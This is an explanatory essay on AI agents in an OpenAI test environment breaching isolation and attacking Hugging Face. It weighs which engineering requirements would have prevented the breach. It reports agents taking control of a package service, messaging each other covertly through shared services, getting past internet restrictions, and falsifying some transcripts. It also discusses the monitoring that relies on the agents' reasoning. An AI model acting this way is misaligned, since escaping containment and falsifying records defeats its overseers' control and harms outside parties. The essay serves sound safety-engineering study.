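A requirement to preserve isolation, such as "No agent shall be able to read what another agent has written", would have covered the incident without mentioning the package service. A tester can check it by leaving a marker in every shared service from one environment and looking for it from another. The requirement also applies whatever the agents' motive, which is useful because the two accounts of that motive differ. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

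The detection half might have worked too. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, a response within an hour would have been early enough. But the company made this estimate after learning what to look for, and the monitoring relies partly on the agents' written reasoning.

The design extension requirement would also have covered the route out, by requiring designers to block the package service's path to the internet. Removing every outside connection would have protected Hugging Face but not OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had accepted the connection because some jobs needed packages, but it removed the package service from that research environment after the incident.

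Narrowing the domain would have helped less reliably. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have tried to exclude them. But a task that every model has failed may still have a solution, and excluding it would weaken a test meant to find the limits of a new model. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board, so limiting their effort might have helped, but it would also have weakened the test.

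Several events before the attack could have triggered conditional requirements. On 8 May, an agent tried to get past the internet restrictions. By 26 May, agents had succeeded, and an internal team had seen some of this activity. A rule to stop after any unapproved connection would have applied six weeks before the attack began.

However, OpenAI could have obeyed the coding agent's rule and still had the incident, because the rule ends the stoppage once the company has closed the route. On 5 July, after the package service broke down, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and let testing resume on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages, and they later used a different flaw to reach the internet. A better wording would keep the agents stopped until testers had shown that isolation held even with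 the package service under an agent's control.

A conditional rule also needs trustworthy records. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The safest requirement is that the agents cannot write to the records.

Some plausible requirements would not have covered the Hugging Face incident. A rule protecting OpenAI's customers would not have applied, because the attack did not affect their data. A limit on what each agent could do alone would not have restricted what they achieved together. A threshold based on model size would have been little use, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model behind most of the activity as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A requirement to match safeguards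 to measured capability could not have protected the capability test itself, because the capability had not yet been measured.

### The danger of hindsight

Choosing the right requirements is easy after reading the incident report. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. But one of the outside investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had not expected anything like it.

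A fair test counts only requirements that follow from a principle engineers already held. "Assume that any one safeguard has failed" passes, since nuclear and security engineers have used it for decades, but "Stop agents from hiding messages in folder names" does not. The rule about unapproved connections is in between, because its value depends on how many similar events were harmless. Stopping for two such events would have caused little disruption, but if there were 2,000, staff would probably have found a way around the rule.

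The evidence for the warnings is also one-sided. Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's account, so the history from May to early July comes almost entirely from the company's own investigation.

### What survives each kind of ignorance

With those cautions, the approaches compare as follows:

| Requirement | Unimagined failure mode | Unknown trigger | Unknown frequency |
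|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve a function | Works if the loss is detectable | Works | Works, but the necessary reliability is unclear |
| Assume that a safeguard has failed | Works for the safeguards considered | Works | Works, with the same gap |
| Remove the means of harm | Works if the harm has no other means | Works | Works |
| Narrow the domain and add margin | Mostly fails | Works only if the trigger is outside the domain | Helps by reducing the number of demands |
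| Tighten after a warning | Works only if a recognisable warning comes first | Has the same limit | Works, and the warnings supply data |

A company that knows little about how its agent fails should therefore start by removing the agent's means of causing the worst harms. It should then design safeguards that keep the agent isolated even if any one of them fails, and use conditional rules to correct its guesses about how often failures occur. Limiting the agent's domain is a useful supplement to these measures, but the company should not rely mainly on it. The remaining risk still can't be measured, so the company can't give regulators a numerical estimate of it.

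Better records could change this ranking. Suppose a company sorts its agents' failures into types. A standard statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new type:

P(new type) ≈ n₁ / N

The chance that the next failure will be of a new type can be estimated as n₁/N, where N is the number of failures recorded and n₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. With 200 failures and 12 such types, the chance is about 6 per cent. Engineers could reasonably rely on a list of known failure modes if the estimate fell to 0.5 per cent and stayed there through several new models, but not if it jumped with each one. It would have to hold across models because it assumes that future failures come from the same mix as past ones.

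Investigating the causes of incidents could reveal unknown triggers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish the conditions of an incident, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies address its causes. OpenAI already has some of this evidence from one training run behind the main model, in which agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on and sometimes earned rewards for it. If removing those rewards also stopped the behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, engineers would have more reason to trust a limited domain.

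OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test OpenAI based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and the newer Astra model did so in none. This result is promising, but it concerns a failure mode that is already known. To test whether requirements can cover an unknown one, researchers could give engineers a description of a system as it stood before an incident they haven't heard about, ask them to write requirements, and check which would have prevented the incident.
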